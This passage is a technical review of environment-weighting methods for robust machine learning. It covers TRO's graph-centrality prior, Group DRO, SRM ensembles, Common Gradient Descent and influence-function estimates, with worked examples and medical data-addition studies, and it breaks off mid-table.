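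After this rescaling, no environment can have more than $e\approx2.72$ times the prior weight of another. With six training environments, the largest possible prior weight is 0.35. The prior can therefore be very strong or very mild for the same graph, depending on a step the paper does not mention.

### The objective

TRO starts from Group DRO's set of mixtures and restricts it to weights near the prior:

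$$\min_f\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{e=1}^{m}q_e\hat R_e(f)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad D(q,p)\le\tau$$

For three environments, the allowed weights are those in the triangle that also lie in a disc around $p$. Qiao and Peng then replace the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_f\;\max_{q}\;\left[\sum_{e=1}^{m}q_e\hat R_e(f)-\lambda\,\|q-p\|_2^2\right]$$

They describe $D$ as the $\ell_2$ distance, which they chose for its strong convexity. Only the squared distance is strongly convex, so this report uses the square.

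Qian, Zhu and colleagues had already proposed this objective in *Robust Optimization over Multiple Domains* (2018), with $\lambda/2$ in place of $\lambda$. They wanted a single cloud model to read handwritten digits, house numbers and car plates. They added the penalty to keep one domain with very high losses from taking over training. Their prior could be uniform or come from side information, such as the applications' budgets or popularity. TRO's contribution is to take the prior from a graph.

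For a fixed model, the best weights have a simple form. Let $R$ be the vector of losses $\hat R_e(f)$. Completing the square gives

$$q\cdot R-\lambda\|q-p\|_2^2=-\lambda\left\|q-\left(p+\frac{R}{2\lambda}\right)\right\|_2^2+\text{terms without }q.$$

Maximising the left side therefore means finding the point of the simplex nearest to $p+R/(2\lambda)$. This projection subtracts the same number from every coordinate and sets negative results to zero, with the number chosen so that the weights sum to one. If no weight reaches zero, the result is

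$$q_e=p_e+\frac{\hat R_e(f)-\bar R}{2\lambda},$$

where $\bar R$ is the plain average of the $m$ losses. An environment gets more than its prior weight if its loss is above average, and $\lambda$ sets how much more.

Take the data-driven prior for the chain, and suppose the losses on environments 1, 2 and 3 are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.50. The weights are:

| $\lambda$ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
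| 1 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

As $\lambda$ grows, the weights approach the prior, and TRO becomes training with fixed weights. As $\lambda$ falls, all the weight moves to the environment with the highest loss, as in Group DRO.

The penalty and the constraint behave differently during training. With a fixed $\tau$, the weights move to the edge of the disc however small the differences between losses, unless they meet the edge of the simplex first. With a fixed $\lambda$, they move back towards the prior as the losses become more equal. Qiao and Peng call $\lambda$ a dual variable. A full primal-dual method would adjust it until the constraint held, but they chose it from a grid of six values between 0.001 and 100.

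### How far the prior binds

On the flood data, Qiao and Peng report the best results at $\lambda=0.01$, with little change over a wide range of values. At 0.01, the prior has very little force. The projection puts all the weight on environment $i$ if, for every other environment $j$,

$$\hat R_i-\hat R_j\ge2\lambda\,(1-p_i+p_j).$$

The right side is at most $4\lambda$, or 0.04, for any prior. In the chain, environment 1 gets all the weight once its loss exceeds that of environment 2 by 0.027 and that of environment 3 by 0.020.

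A small difference in loss between environments is enough to override any prior. Suppose a classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0.60 on every example in one environment and 0.63 on every example in another. The usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, then differs by 0.049, which is already enough.

The prior can also have only a limited effect on the final model's worst training loss. The squared distance between two points of the simplex is at most 2, so the penalty is at most $2\lambda$. For every model, TRO's objective is therefore between the worst training loss minus $2\lambda$ and the worst training loss. This means a model that exactly minimises TRO's objective has a worst training loss at most $2\lambda$ above the lowest that Group DRO could achieve. At $\lambda=0.01$, this bound is 0.02, or 0.014 if the penalty used the unsquared distance.

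The prior could still matter within this margin. Two models with worst training losses of 0.30 and 0.31 may differ by more than 0.01 on an unseen environment, and the prior can determine which one is selected. But if TRO clearly outperforms Group DRO at such a small $\lambda$, the penalty may not be the cause, because the two methods also update their weights differently and both stop before reaching an exact solution.

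### The updates

TRO does not solve for the best weights at each step. It alternates between a gradient step on the model's parameters $\theta$ and a gradient step on the weights:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\sum_{e}q_e\nabla_\theta\hat R_e(f),\qquad q\leftarrow\Pi\left(q+\eta_q\left[R-2\lambda(q-p)\right]\right)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the projection onto the simplex, and $\eta_\theta$ and $\eta_q$ are step sizes. The losses again come from small batches. This update can make a weight exactly zero because it adds to the weights, unlike Group DRO's exponential update, which multiplies them and so never makes one exactly zero.

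If the weights start at the data-driven prior, with the losses above and $\eta_q=0.1$, one step changes them to 0.222, 0.566 and 0.212. The prior has no effect in this step because the weights still equal it. Later it pulls each weight back, but at $\lambda=0.01$ this pull never has more effect than a change of 0.02 in the loss. If the losses stayed the same, the weight of environment 2 would reach zero after about 60 steps.

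The step size can therefore cause much of the effect that $\lambda$ appears to have. With $\eta_q=0.0001$, the smallest value in Qiao and Peng's search, environment 2 would keep some weight for about 60,000 steps. A short training run would then stay close to its starting weights, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Qiao and Peng's published algorithm does not specify those weights, while Qian and colleagues start with equal ones. With a small step size, TRO stays close to equal weighting if it starts there, but if it starts from the centrality prior, centrality can influence training even when the penalty is negligible.

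### What the convergence theorems promise

Qiao and Peng prove two theorems about these updates. For convex losses, they bound the duality gap, which is the difference between the worst penalised loss of the trained model and the lowest penalised loss that any model could reach under the trained weights. At an exact solution the gap is zero. After $T$ steps, its expected value is at most

$$\frac{3R_\Theta G_\theta+3G_q}{\sqrt T},$$

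where $R_\Theta$ bounds the size of the parameters, and $G_\theta$ and $G_q$ bound the size of the gradients. This is the same rate as in Sagawa and colleagues' theorem for Group DRO. The first step of the proof averages over all the rounds, so the guarantee applies to the averaged parameters and weights rather than the last ones.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so they need the weaker theorem for that case. Under this theorem, training approaches a point where the gradient with respect to the model's parameters is at most $\epsilon$ and the weights are within $\delta$ of the worst case for that model. The gradient can also be small at a poor local minimum, so the theorem does not guarantee a good model.

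Qiao and Peng state that this takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ gradient evaluations. That is correct for a fixed $\delta$, but their bound also grows in proportion to $1/\delta$. If $\delta$ has to shrink as fast as $\epsilon^2$, the order is $1/\epsilon^6$, which matches the rate that Qian and colleagues prove without a penalty.

Qian and colleagues also show that a squared penalty speeds up convergence. The penalty makes the best weights unique and stable, so the gradient reaches size $\epsilon$ in about $1/\epsilon^4$ steps, up to a logarithmic factor, while the error in the weights also shrinks. Their theorem covers TRO's objective, but its bound on the weights' error is proportional to $1/\lambda$, so a weak penalty helps little. The theorem also requires a step size of $1/(\lambda t)$ at step $t$. TRO's penalty coefficient of 0.01 corresponds to $\lambda = 0.02$ in their notation,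 so the first step size would be 50, while the largest step size in Qiao and Peng's search is 1.

These theorems hold wherever the prior comes from, so they apply equally to a uniform prior and to one that favours the least central environment. They describe how quickly the algorithm solves the training problem and give no information about the risk on an unseen environment.

### Duplicate environments

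Centrality depends on how the data is divided into environments. A data set might list one hospital under two names, or split one flood's images into two events. In the chain, suppose environment 3 has an exact copy, 3′. Then 3′ is also a neighbour of 2, and 3 and 3′ are neighbours of each other because the distance between them is zero.

Environment 2 now lies between 1 and 3 and also between 1 and 3′, so its data-driven score rises from 1 to 2. Its prior weight rises from 0.58 to 0.71, although the data contain nothing new. Each of the other three environments gets 0.10. Environment 1's weight falls by more than half, and the two copies together have slightly less weight than environment 3 had alone. If environment 3 appeared five times, environment 2's weight would be 0.96.

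With the physical prior, by contrast, the shortest paths to the test environments now divide equally between 3 and 3′, so each has a score of 2 instead of 4, the same as environment 2. Environments 2, 3 and 3′ each get a weight of 0.32, and environment 1 gets 0.04. The combined weight of 3 and 3′ is 0.64, down from 0.87 for environment 3 alone, because the softmax exponentiates the scores, so two scores of 2 contribute less than one score of 4.

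If the betweenness scores are divided by the number of pairs, copying raises the copied environment's share instead. The data-driven score of environment 2 falls from 1 to 2/3, and its prior weight falls from 0.58 to 0.39. The two copies of environment 3 now have a total weight of 0.40, up from 0.21.

In *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) designed weights that resist this kind of change. Their main example is a news feed in which one group posts many versions of the same message. Every item must have a positive weight, and similar items must have similar weights. Adding near-copies of an item should change only the weights of items near it.

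Their simplest rule for a graph treats two nodes as clones if they are neighbours and share all their other neighbours. Each class of clones gets the same total weight, divided equally among its members. In the chain with the extra copy, the classes are {1}, {2} and {3, 3′}, so the weights are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Environment 2 has the same weight as before the copy was added.

Near-copies are harder to handle because whether two nodes share all their neighbours depends on the cut-off for drawing edges. Berriaud and colleagues therefore average the weights over all cut-offs from zero to a chosen maximum $\alpha$. Suppose three environments are at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, a near-copy of the third is at 2.1, and $\alpha$ is 1.5. The near-copy counts as a clone except at cut-offs below 0.1 or between 1 and 1.1. The third environment and its near-copy have a combined weight of 0.36,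 compared with 0.33 for the third environment if the near-copy were absent. Equal weights would give the pair 0.50.

They also prove a limit, independent of the number of copies, on how much weight near-copies can gain. In this example, the limit is above 1, so it doesn't constrain the gain, which is only about 0.02. The limit becomes useful when the copies are much closer together relative to $\alpha$.

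This rule gives no extra weight to central environments, but Berriaud and colleagues' more general construction could. It merges each class of clones into one node, computes any symmetric weighting on the smaller graph, and divides each node's weight among its clones. Applied to TRO's data-driven prior, it would leave environment 2 with 0.58 and give 3 and 3′ 0.11 each. Averaging over cut-offs would weaken the preference for central environments, because betweenness is zero when the cut-off is too low to join any pair or high enough to join every pair. With the three environments at 0, 1 and 2 and the same $\alpha$, the middle one would get 0.41 instead of 0.58.

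Berriaud and colleagues tested their weights on synthetic feeds, not on training environments. They also point out that their method reduces the weight of genuine agreement along with that of copies. Likewise, two hospitals with similar patients may be independent sources, and treating them as clones would then discard evidence that such hospitals are common.

### From environments to ensembles

TRO trains one model. *Structure-informed Risk Minimization for Robust Ensemble Learning* (Qiao, Chen and Peng, 2025) applies the idea to an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several trained models. Engineers often use validation data to choose how much weight each model gets, but this data may not resemble what the ensemble meets later. Structure-informed risk minimisation (SRM) instead chooses the weights for the worst case over an uncertainty set, and uses the relations between training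 distributions to keep that set plausible. Between TRO and SRM, *Ensemble Pruning for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Qiao and Peng) used relations between the models' predictions to decide which models to keep.

Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, describe an implementation of SRM that they used as a baseline. It has two sets of weights. The model weights $w$ combine the predictions, and the environment weights $q$ set how much each environment's loss counts while $w$ is being learned. The components they list fit the objective

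$$\min_w\;\max_q\;\left[\sum_{e}q_e\hat R_e(w)-\lambda\sum_{e}q_e\log\frac{q_e}{p_e}\right],$$

where $\hat R_e(w)$ is the ensemble's loss on environment $e$. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior, with $\lambda=1$. The implementation alternates gradient updates of $w$ and $q$ for 200 iterations.

With a KL penalty, the best environment weights for a fixed ensemble are

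$$q_e=\frac{p_e\exp(\hat R_e/\lambda)}{\sum_j p_j\exp(\hat R_j/\lambda)}.$$

With the losses of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.50 and TRO's data-driven prior, $\lambda=1$ gives weights of 0.24, 0.54 and 0.22. The prior therefore has much more influence than in TRO with $\lambda=0.01$, and no environment's weight falls to zero.

Their implementation takes the prior from closeness rather than betweenness. On the chain 1-2-3, a softmax of closeness would give 0.29, 0.41 and 0.29, which favors the middle less strongly than betweenness does. Closeness also uses distances directly, so it doesn't need the cut-off that betweenness needs. Copies distort closeness too. Adding 3′ would raise the combined weight of environment 3 and its copy from 0.29 to 0.48.

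Learning only the ensemble weights avoids two problems with TRO. First, Cetinkaya and colleagues' ensembles have eight models, and eight weights can rarely fit every training example, so the environment weights keep the effect they can lose in a large network. Second, the usual classification loss is convex in the ensemble weights, so guarantees like TRO's for convex losses can apply. However, the models themselves don't change, so if all eight make the same mistake in a new environment, no choice of ensemble weights can correct it.

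The matrix of pairwise relations adds computation. According to Cetinkaya and colleagues, an SRM iteration takes on the order of $M^2NK$ operations for $M$ models, $N$ examples and $K$ classes, compared with $MNK$ for Group DRO. On a set of news headlines, learning the weights took 8.3 seconds with SRM and 4.7 with Group DRO, which is small compared with the time needed to run the language models.

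In their implementation, the nodes of the graph are the classes the model predicts, not hospitals or years. The distance between two classes is a Wasserstein distance between the models' predictions on examples of each. On CivilComments, where the model labels comments as toxic or non-toxic, the graph has only two nodes. Two nodes are always equally close to each other, so closeness gives a uniform prior. SRM's score on that data set therefore cannot show whether centrality helps.

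## Measuring an environment's influence by gradients and by removal

An environment's influence is how much training on it lowers the risk on other environments. Engineers can measure it by changing the environment's weight and comparing the risk on the others before and after. A central position in a graph does not show that an environment has this effect.

### Influence as an effect on other environments

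Let $f$ be the model trained on all the environments and $f_{-e}$ the model trained without environment $e$. The influence of $e$ on another environment $e'$ is

$$I(e\to e')=R_{e'}(f_{-e})-R_{e'}(f).$$

A positive value means that $e$ helps $e'$, because removing $e$ raises the risk on $e'$. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) applies the same idea to any measurement on a model and any group of examples. A second version of influence changes the weight of $e$ very slightly instead of removing it, which takes less computation.

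Influence is different from high loss, large size and centrality. As an invented example, suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and three hospitals have risks of $\theta^2$ for A, $(\theta-1)^2+3$ for B and $(\theta-2)^2$ for C. With equal weights, training ends at $\theta=1$, where the risks are 1, 3 and 1. Removing each hospital in turn has these effects:

| Removed | New $\theta$ | Change in risk on A | Change in risk on B | Change in risk on C |
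|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.75 | +0.25 | +1.25 |

Hospital B has the highest loss and lies between the other two, yet its influence is zero because A and C together already lead to the model that suits B best. Its influence would still be zero if B supplied 98% of the patients and A and C 1% each. With small samples, B's data would make the estimate of $\theta$ less noisy, but these exact risks leave out that effect. Hospital A helps B and harms C, so an environment's influence depends on the target.

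Influence is also only loosely connected with size in real data. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, estimated the influence of each crowdworker who had written sentences for MultiNLI. The number of examples a worker contributed did not predict their influence on test performance, and workers whose examples improved the model on some genres of text made it worse on others. In a second data set, about chemicals and diseases, they grouped examples by the automatic rule that had labelled them. There, a rule's influence increased with the number of examples it labelled but not with its accuracy.

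Measuring a training environment's influence on an unseen environment would require labelled data from the unseen one. Researchers instead measure how training environments influence each other and assume that the results also hold for unseen environments.

### Common Gradient Descent

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, use influence to set the weights during training. Their method, Common Gradient Descent (CGD), favours the environment on which the next training step would most reduce the total loss over all environments.

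Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the loss on environment $e$. A step of size $\eta$ on environment $j$ alone changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta g_j$. To first order, the loss on environment $i$ becomes

$$\hat R_i(\theta-\eta g_j)\approx\hat R_i(\theta)-\eta\, g_i\cdot g_j.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the step also lowers the loss on $i$. If they point in opposite directions, it raises that loss. Adding up over all $i$, the best environment to train on is the one with the largest $g_j\cdot\sum_i g_i$. Because a single batch gives a noisy estimate of this score, CGD changes the weights gradually:

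$$q_j\leftarrow\frac{q_j\exp\left(\eta_q\, g_j\cdot\sum_i g_i\right)}{\sum_s q_s\exp\left(\eta_q\, g_s\cdot\sum_i g_i\right)}$$

This is Group DRO's update with the loss replaced by the gradient score.

The lengths of gradients vary widely between tasks and over the course of training, which makes this update unstable. Piratla and colleagues therefore keep only the angle between two gradients and take the scale from the losses, so that the score becomes

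$$\sum_i\sqrt{\hat R_i\hat R_j}\,\cos(g_i,g_j).$$

Suppose three environments all have a loss of 1, and their gradients point at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees. The middle environment scores 2.73 and each outer one 2.37. Starting from equal weights with $\eta_q=1$, one update changes the weights to 0.29, 0.42 and 0.29. If the losses and angles stayed the same, the middle environment would have 95% of the weight after ten updates. But an outer environment gets the highest score once its loss is about 30% above the others'. If all the gradients are at right angles, each environment's score is its loss, and the method reduces to Group DRO.

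The score includes each environment's effect on itself, which is 1 in this example, so it doesn't measure only influence on other environments. It also covers only the next training step. For large networks, Piratla and colleagues compute it from the last three layers to save time.

CGD provably reaches a point where the gradient of the average loss is at most $\epsilon$, in a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$. This average weights every environment equally, and the theorem does not bound the loss on the worst environment, seen or unseen. If the losses are convex, a model with a very small gradient has nearly the same average loss as the model that equal weights would produce. The proof covers the first version of the update, which uses raw gradients, but the experiments use the rescaled version.

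### CGD on toy data

Piratla and colleagues compared CGD with Group DRO on three artificial problems, each with three environments and a linear classifier. In the first, they flipped 20% of the training labels in one large environment. In the second, the correct decision boundary turned by 30 degrees from each environment to the next. In the third, they added a feature that matched the label always in the first environment, about 60% of the time in the second, and never in the third. The table gives the highest test loss in any environment, averaged over six runs.

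| | Training examples | Group DRO | CGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | 450, 450, 100 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Rotated boundaries | 499, 499, 2 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Spurious feature | 490, 490, 20 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

When one environment had noisy labels, Group DRO trained almost entirely on that environment, while CGD spread its weight more widely. With the spurious feature, CGD put most weight on the second environment, where that feature was least predictive of the label in either direction.

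The experiment with rotated boundaries comes closest to testing whether centrality matters. CGD gave most of the weight to the middle environment, while Group DRO split it between the two outer ones. The middle boundary is the best compromise for all three environments, so the target classifier was the same for both methods. Group DRO did worse because it put half its weight on an outer environment with only two examples. The middle environment was also one of the two large ones, so the experiment shows the harm of relying on a tiny environment at least as much as the benefit of relying on a central one.

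None of the three comparisons includes equal weights, although CGD's theorem concerns the equally weighted average. All the test environments also appeared in training. When Piratla and colleagues repeated the experiments with handwritten digits and a neural network, CGD's worst-group accuracy was higher than Group DRO's by 2.9 points with label noise, 4.4 with rotation and 1.4 with a spurious colour.

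### CGD on real data

Piratla and colleagues also tested CGD on seven data sets of photographs, satellite images, tissue scans and text. Scores are worst-group accuracy in per cent, except for PovertyMap (the lower of the urban and rural correlations) and Camelyon17 (average accuracy).

| | Test environments | ERM | Group DRO | CGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Seen | 61.2 | 85.0 | 88.9 |
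| CelebA | Seen | 45.2 | 86.1 | 90.0 |
| MultiNLI | Seen | 69.0 | 76.6 | 76.1 |
| CivilComments | Seen | 56.0 | 70.0 | 69.1 |
| PovertyMap | Seen countries | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| PovertyMap | New countries | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| FMoW | New years | 32.3 | 30.8 | 32.0 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 70.3 | 68.4 | 69.4 |

On environments seen in training, CGD did much better than ERM on four data sets and about as well on PovertyMap. It beat Group DRO by about four points on Waterbirds and CelebA and was slightly behind it on the two text data sets. The lead on Waterbirds depends on which Group DRO result is the baseline, since Sagawa and colleagues had reached 91.4% there with Group DRO. Fixed weights based only on group size scored 86.9% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA, so most of the gain over ERM did not require gradients.

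On unseen environments, CGD scored between Group DRO and ERM all three times. The gaps are no larger than the variation between runs, so these results don't show that CGD does worse than ERM. They also don't support the idea that weighting environments by influence lowers risk on new ones.

### Equal influence as a sign of robustness

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*, use influence to check a trained model rather than to train it. They start from the influence function, a tool from statistics that estimates how a trained model would change if some of its data had slightly more weight. They divide the network into a part that extracts features, which they hold fixed, and a top part with parameters $\gamma$ that turns the features into a prediction. If environment $e$ gets a small extra weight $\delta$, then $\gamma$ changes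 at the rate

$$\mathrm{IF}_e=-H^{-1}\nabla_\gamma\hat R_e(f),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. Multiplying this by the gradient on another environment gives the effect on that environment's risk, $-g_{e'}\cdot H^{-1}g_e$. CGD's score has the same form without the Hessian and with the opposite sign.

In the three-hospital example, the Hessian is 2 and the gradients at $\theta=1$ for A, B and C are 2, 0 and −2. The influences are therefore −1, 0 and 1, so extra weight on A lowers $\theta$, extra weight on B leaves it unchanged, and extra weight on C raises it.

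Ye and colleagues summarise how much the influences differ in one number:

$$V=\ln\left\|\mathrm{Cov}_e(\mathrm{IF}_e)\right\|_2$$

With a single parameter, this is the logarithm of the variance, which for the hospitals is ln(2/3), or about −0.41. With more parameters, it is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix.

They take a low value as a sign of robustness. They argue that if the model uses only features that have the same relation to the label in every environment, extra weight on any environment should change the model in the same way. When the training objective is the plain average of the environments' losses, the gradients sum to zero at the trained model, and so do the influences. If the influences are equal, they must therefore all be zero, which means that the gradient is zero in each environment. If the loss is also convex in $\gamma$, the same top part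 is best for every training environment, which is the condition that invariant risk minimisation is designed to impose.

The index has no natural threshold, so Ye and colleagues compute a baseline. They pool all the training examples, split them at random into the same number of artificial environments, and recalculate the index for the same model. If the index for the real environments is well above this baseline, the model relies on features whose relation to the label varies between environments.

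Ye and colleagues trained 501 models by ERM on five Colored MNIST environments, varying how much the reliability of colour differed between them. The index correlated with that difference at 0.99. In further tests with IRM and REx at several penalty strengths, its correlation with accuracy in the worst environment was between −0.84 and −0.98. But like REx, the index does not detect a cue that works equally well in all the training environments and fails later. They accept this limit by explicitly assuming that whatever is invariant across the training environments is invariant everywhere.

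They also tested the index on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs. With one collection, S, held out, the index was close to its shuffled baseline for ERM but clearly above it for Group DRO. This suggested that Group DRO would do worse, and its lowest accuracy on any of the four collections was 60.2%, compared with 62.8% for ERM. With C held out instead, the index was close to the baseline for both methods, and their lowest accuracies were 70.6% for Group DRO and 72.5% for ERM. But three of the four collections in this score also occur in training, so it may not measure performance on the unseen one. Small differences in the index were not informative. Mixup, which trains on blends of examples, had a higher index than ERM in all four versions of the test but slightly higher accuracy in three.

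Ye and colleagues treat an environment's unusually large influence as a warning that the model depends on something peculiar to the data, while other methods favour the most influential environment. The apparent conflict arises because the two approaches measure different things. CGD favours environments whose gradients agree with the others', so a large score means a shared benefit. The index measures how far the model would move, whether or not the move helps any environment. In the hospital example, A and C have the largest influence on $\theta$ and each harms the other, so it would be a mistake to give either more weight because of the size of its influence. Any rule that favours influential environments therefore has to use the sign of the effect and specify which environments should benefit.

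### How accurate the estimates are for whole environments

Influence functions are exact only for infinitesimal changes in weight, and removing an environment is a large change. In the hospital example, A has a third of the weight, so removing it is predicted to raise $\theta$ by 1/3, to 1.33. The true value is 1.5. The estimate is too small because it keeps the old Hessian, although removing A also reduces the curvature, which lets $\theta$ move further. If all environments have the same curvature and the removed one has a share $\alpha$ of the weight, the predicted change is $1-\alpha$ times the true one. The estimate is 10% too small for an environment with a tenth of the weight and 50% too small for one with half, so the error can change the ranking of environments of different sizes.

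Koh, Ang and colleagues measured the error on five real data sets. They built 1,700 groups from each, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and compared the estimated effect of removing each group with the actual effect of retraining without it. The estimates were usually too small, often by a lot, but the groups' order by estimated effect closely matched their order by actual effect, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. The researchers could not explain in general why the orders matched so well, and they constructed artificial cases in which the estimate has the wrong sign.

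Koh, Ang and colleagues tested only logistic regressions, which have convex losses. Even for these models, *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) reports that influence functions are often imprecise and tend to underestimate the effect of removal when there are about as many parameters as examples, or more. The paper's rescaled version is more accurate and takes little extra computation. Group size is also a concern, because removing one of three equally large environments takes away 33% of the data, more than Koh, Ang and colleagues removed in any test.

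The standard estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members, which ignores overlap between them. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for how the examples act together. If $\Delta$ is the estimated change in the parameters after removal and $H_{e'}$ is the Hessian of the target's risk, the estimate becomes

$$I(e\to e')\approx g_{e'}\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H_{e'}\Delta.$$

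For the effect of removing A on the risk at B, the first term is 0, the second adds 0.11, and the true value is 0.25. For the effect on C, the correction changes the estimate from −0.67 to −0.56, further from the true value of −0.75, because $\Delta$ is still too small. Heo and colleagues tested the correction on six combinations of data set and model, including small neural networks. They chose groups of similar examples, which are the hardest case. The standard estimate's rank correlation with retraining ranged from strong to almost zero, and the correction raised it in all six combinations, by up to 0.67. An environment is usually a group of similar examples too, so the standard estimate may rank environments poorly.

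Overlap also matters when engineers choose data by influence. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on about 5% of a pool of 270,000 examples and tested it on seven tasks. Random selection gave an average score of 63.0, while choosing the examples with the highest individual influence gave 57.3 and lowered the score on school mathematics problems from 46.8 to 19.4. Correcting for overlap by penalising examples similar to those already chosen raised the average to 66.9. The most influential examples tend to resemble each other, so choosing them by individual influence produces a narrow training set. Weighting environments by their separate influences could have the same result if several are near-copies.

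### Removing an environment and retraining

Retraining without an environment avoids the errors of these approximations. The leave-one-out runs on the flood data tested how well each model maps the flood left out of its training. Scoring the same models on the other nine floods would measure the influence of the omitted flood.

With ten environments, leave-one-out retraining takes 11 training runs, or 55 with five random seeds per run. The seeds matter because the method is very sensitive to the randomness of training, as *Under the Influence* (2026) notes. Leave-one-out retraining also tends to miss the combined effects of several pieces of data. If two hospitals have nearly the same kind of patients, removing either one changes little because the other remains, so both appear unimportant even though removing both might do great harm. Testing every pair of the ten environments would take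 another 45 runs per seed.

Good scores on the environments left out do not guarantee good scores elsewhere. In Ye and colleagues' example with three Colored MNIST environments, ERM was more accurate than IRM on whichever environment they left out, but IRM was more accurate under the worst colouring, which none of the three contained.

### When an added source does harm

An environment's influence can also be measured by adding it to the training data, and several medical studies have found that adding a source can make a model worse. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognise nine diagnostic labels in chest X-rays from four hospital data sets. They compared models trained on one hospital with models trained on that hospital plus a second. They grouped patients from the two hospitals by hospital and by whether they had the condition, then scored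 each model by its accuracy on the worst of the four groups. Adding the second hospital lowered this score in 47 of 108 cases (43%), even though the test included patients from that hospital. When they kept the total number of images fixed, the score fell in 51% of cases.

They attribute the harm to a shortcut. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of the images in one data set and 1.3% in another. A network trained on both can lower its loss by recognising the hospital and predicting pneumonia more readily for the first, which leads it to miss sick patients at the second. The hospital is easy to recognise, since a network could identify which of the four data sets an image came from 73% of the time using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at its centre. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for the patients whom such a shortcut classifies correctly and fell for the rest, which is good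 evidence for this explanation.

Weighting whole environments cannot remove this shortcut, because any positive weights leave the share of pneumonia within each hospital unchanged, and so the hospital still predicts the disease. Compton and colleagues instead discarded images from one hospital until the disease was equally common in both. This balancing improved the two-hospital model in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had done harm, and in 33 of those the balanced model also beat the model trained on one hospital. But balancing lowered the score in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had not done harm, probably because it discarded data.

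In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) found that adding training data from one hospital can improve predictions at a second hospital and worsen them at a third. They predicted deaths in 12 intensive-care units, training on 1,500 patients from each hospital, and measured the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to one who survived. Adding data from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. The 0.01 drop may be due to chance, because each hospital had 400 test patients and most had death rates of 5% to 10%, so most test sets contain only about 20 to 40 deaths.

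Of the distances tested for predicting which sources would help, the best was based on how easily a classifier could tell two hospitals' patients apart. It had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUC when a model trained on one hospital was used at another, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation in that change. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates were not significantly correlated with the change.

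For hospital 199, adding the three closest hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding the three furthest lowered it to 0.826. Adding the closest three also worked better for hospital 443. But the same three hospitals were closest to both targets, so their data may be more useful in general, regardless of distance. The accuracy for the worst-served group of patients rose from 0.583 to 0.833 at hospital 443 and fell from 0.750 to 0.500 at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues attribute these changes partly to small samples.

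A follow-up study gives less reason to trust such distances. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) used 12 hospitals from the same database and measured accuracy separately for each ethnic group. At hospital 458, adding data from any other hospital improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but almost always reduced it for patients recorded as "other". Neither a group's share of the added data, nor its number of added patients, nor the distance that Shen and colleagues had recommended reliably predicted the change in the group's accuracy. However, they tested the distance separately for each target hospital, with only 11 possible sources per target. A correlation then has to be about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so they could have missed a relation as weak as the one in the earlier study.

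Tan and colleagues found that accuracy was more closely linked to the gap between the share of patients a model predicts will die and the share who do. Groups with a large gap had low accuracy, and for minority groups, sources that widened the gap reduced accuracy. Part of this link is arithmetic, because a model that predicts 10 deaths too many among 100 patients must be wrong about at least 10 of them. The link still suggests comparing a hospital's death rate with the target's as a simple check before adding that hospital. Compton and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the harm from a second hospital tended to be greatest when the disease was much rarer there than at the first.

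## Why centrality should lower the risk on unseen environments, premise by premise

Qiao and Peng object to Group DRO that the training environments with the highest losses need not be the ones most closely connected to unseen environments. They favour central environments instead, on the stated assumption that these also strongly influence unseen ones. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

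1. Close environments have similar prediction rules.
2. Unseen environments lie within the region that the training environments span.
3. Environments that are central among the training ones also lie between them and the unseen ones.
4. More weight on such an environment lowers the risk on its neighbours.
5. The trained model responds to the weights.

### Two examples with a constant predictor

A very simple model makes it possible to calculate what each premise contributes. Suppose every correct answer in environment $e$ is the same number $t_e$, and the model ignores its input and always predicts $\theta$. With squared loss, its risk on $e$ is $(\theta-t_e)^2$. Training with fixed weights gives $\theta=\sum_e q_e t_e$, and Group DRO gives the midpoint between the smallest and largest $t_e$ in training. If the answers in the unseen environments have mean $\bar t$ and variance $v$, the mean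 test risk is

$$(\theta-\bar t)^2+v.$$

The weights affect only the first term, so they help only if they move $\theta$ towards $\bar t$.

On the chain 1-2-3-4-5, let each environment's answer be its position. With environments 1, 2 and 3 for training and 4 and 5 for testing, the results are:

| Weights | $\theta$ | Risk on 4 | Risk on 5 | Mean test risk |
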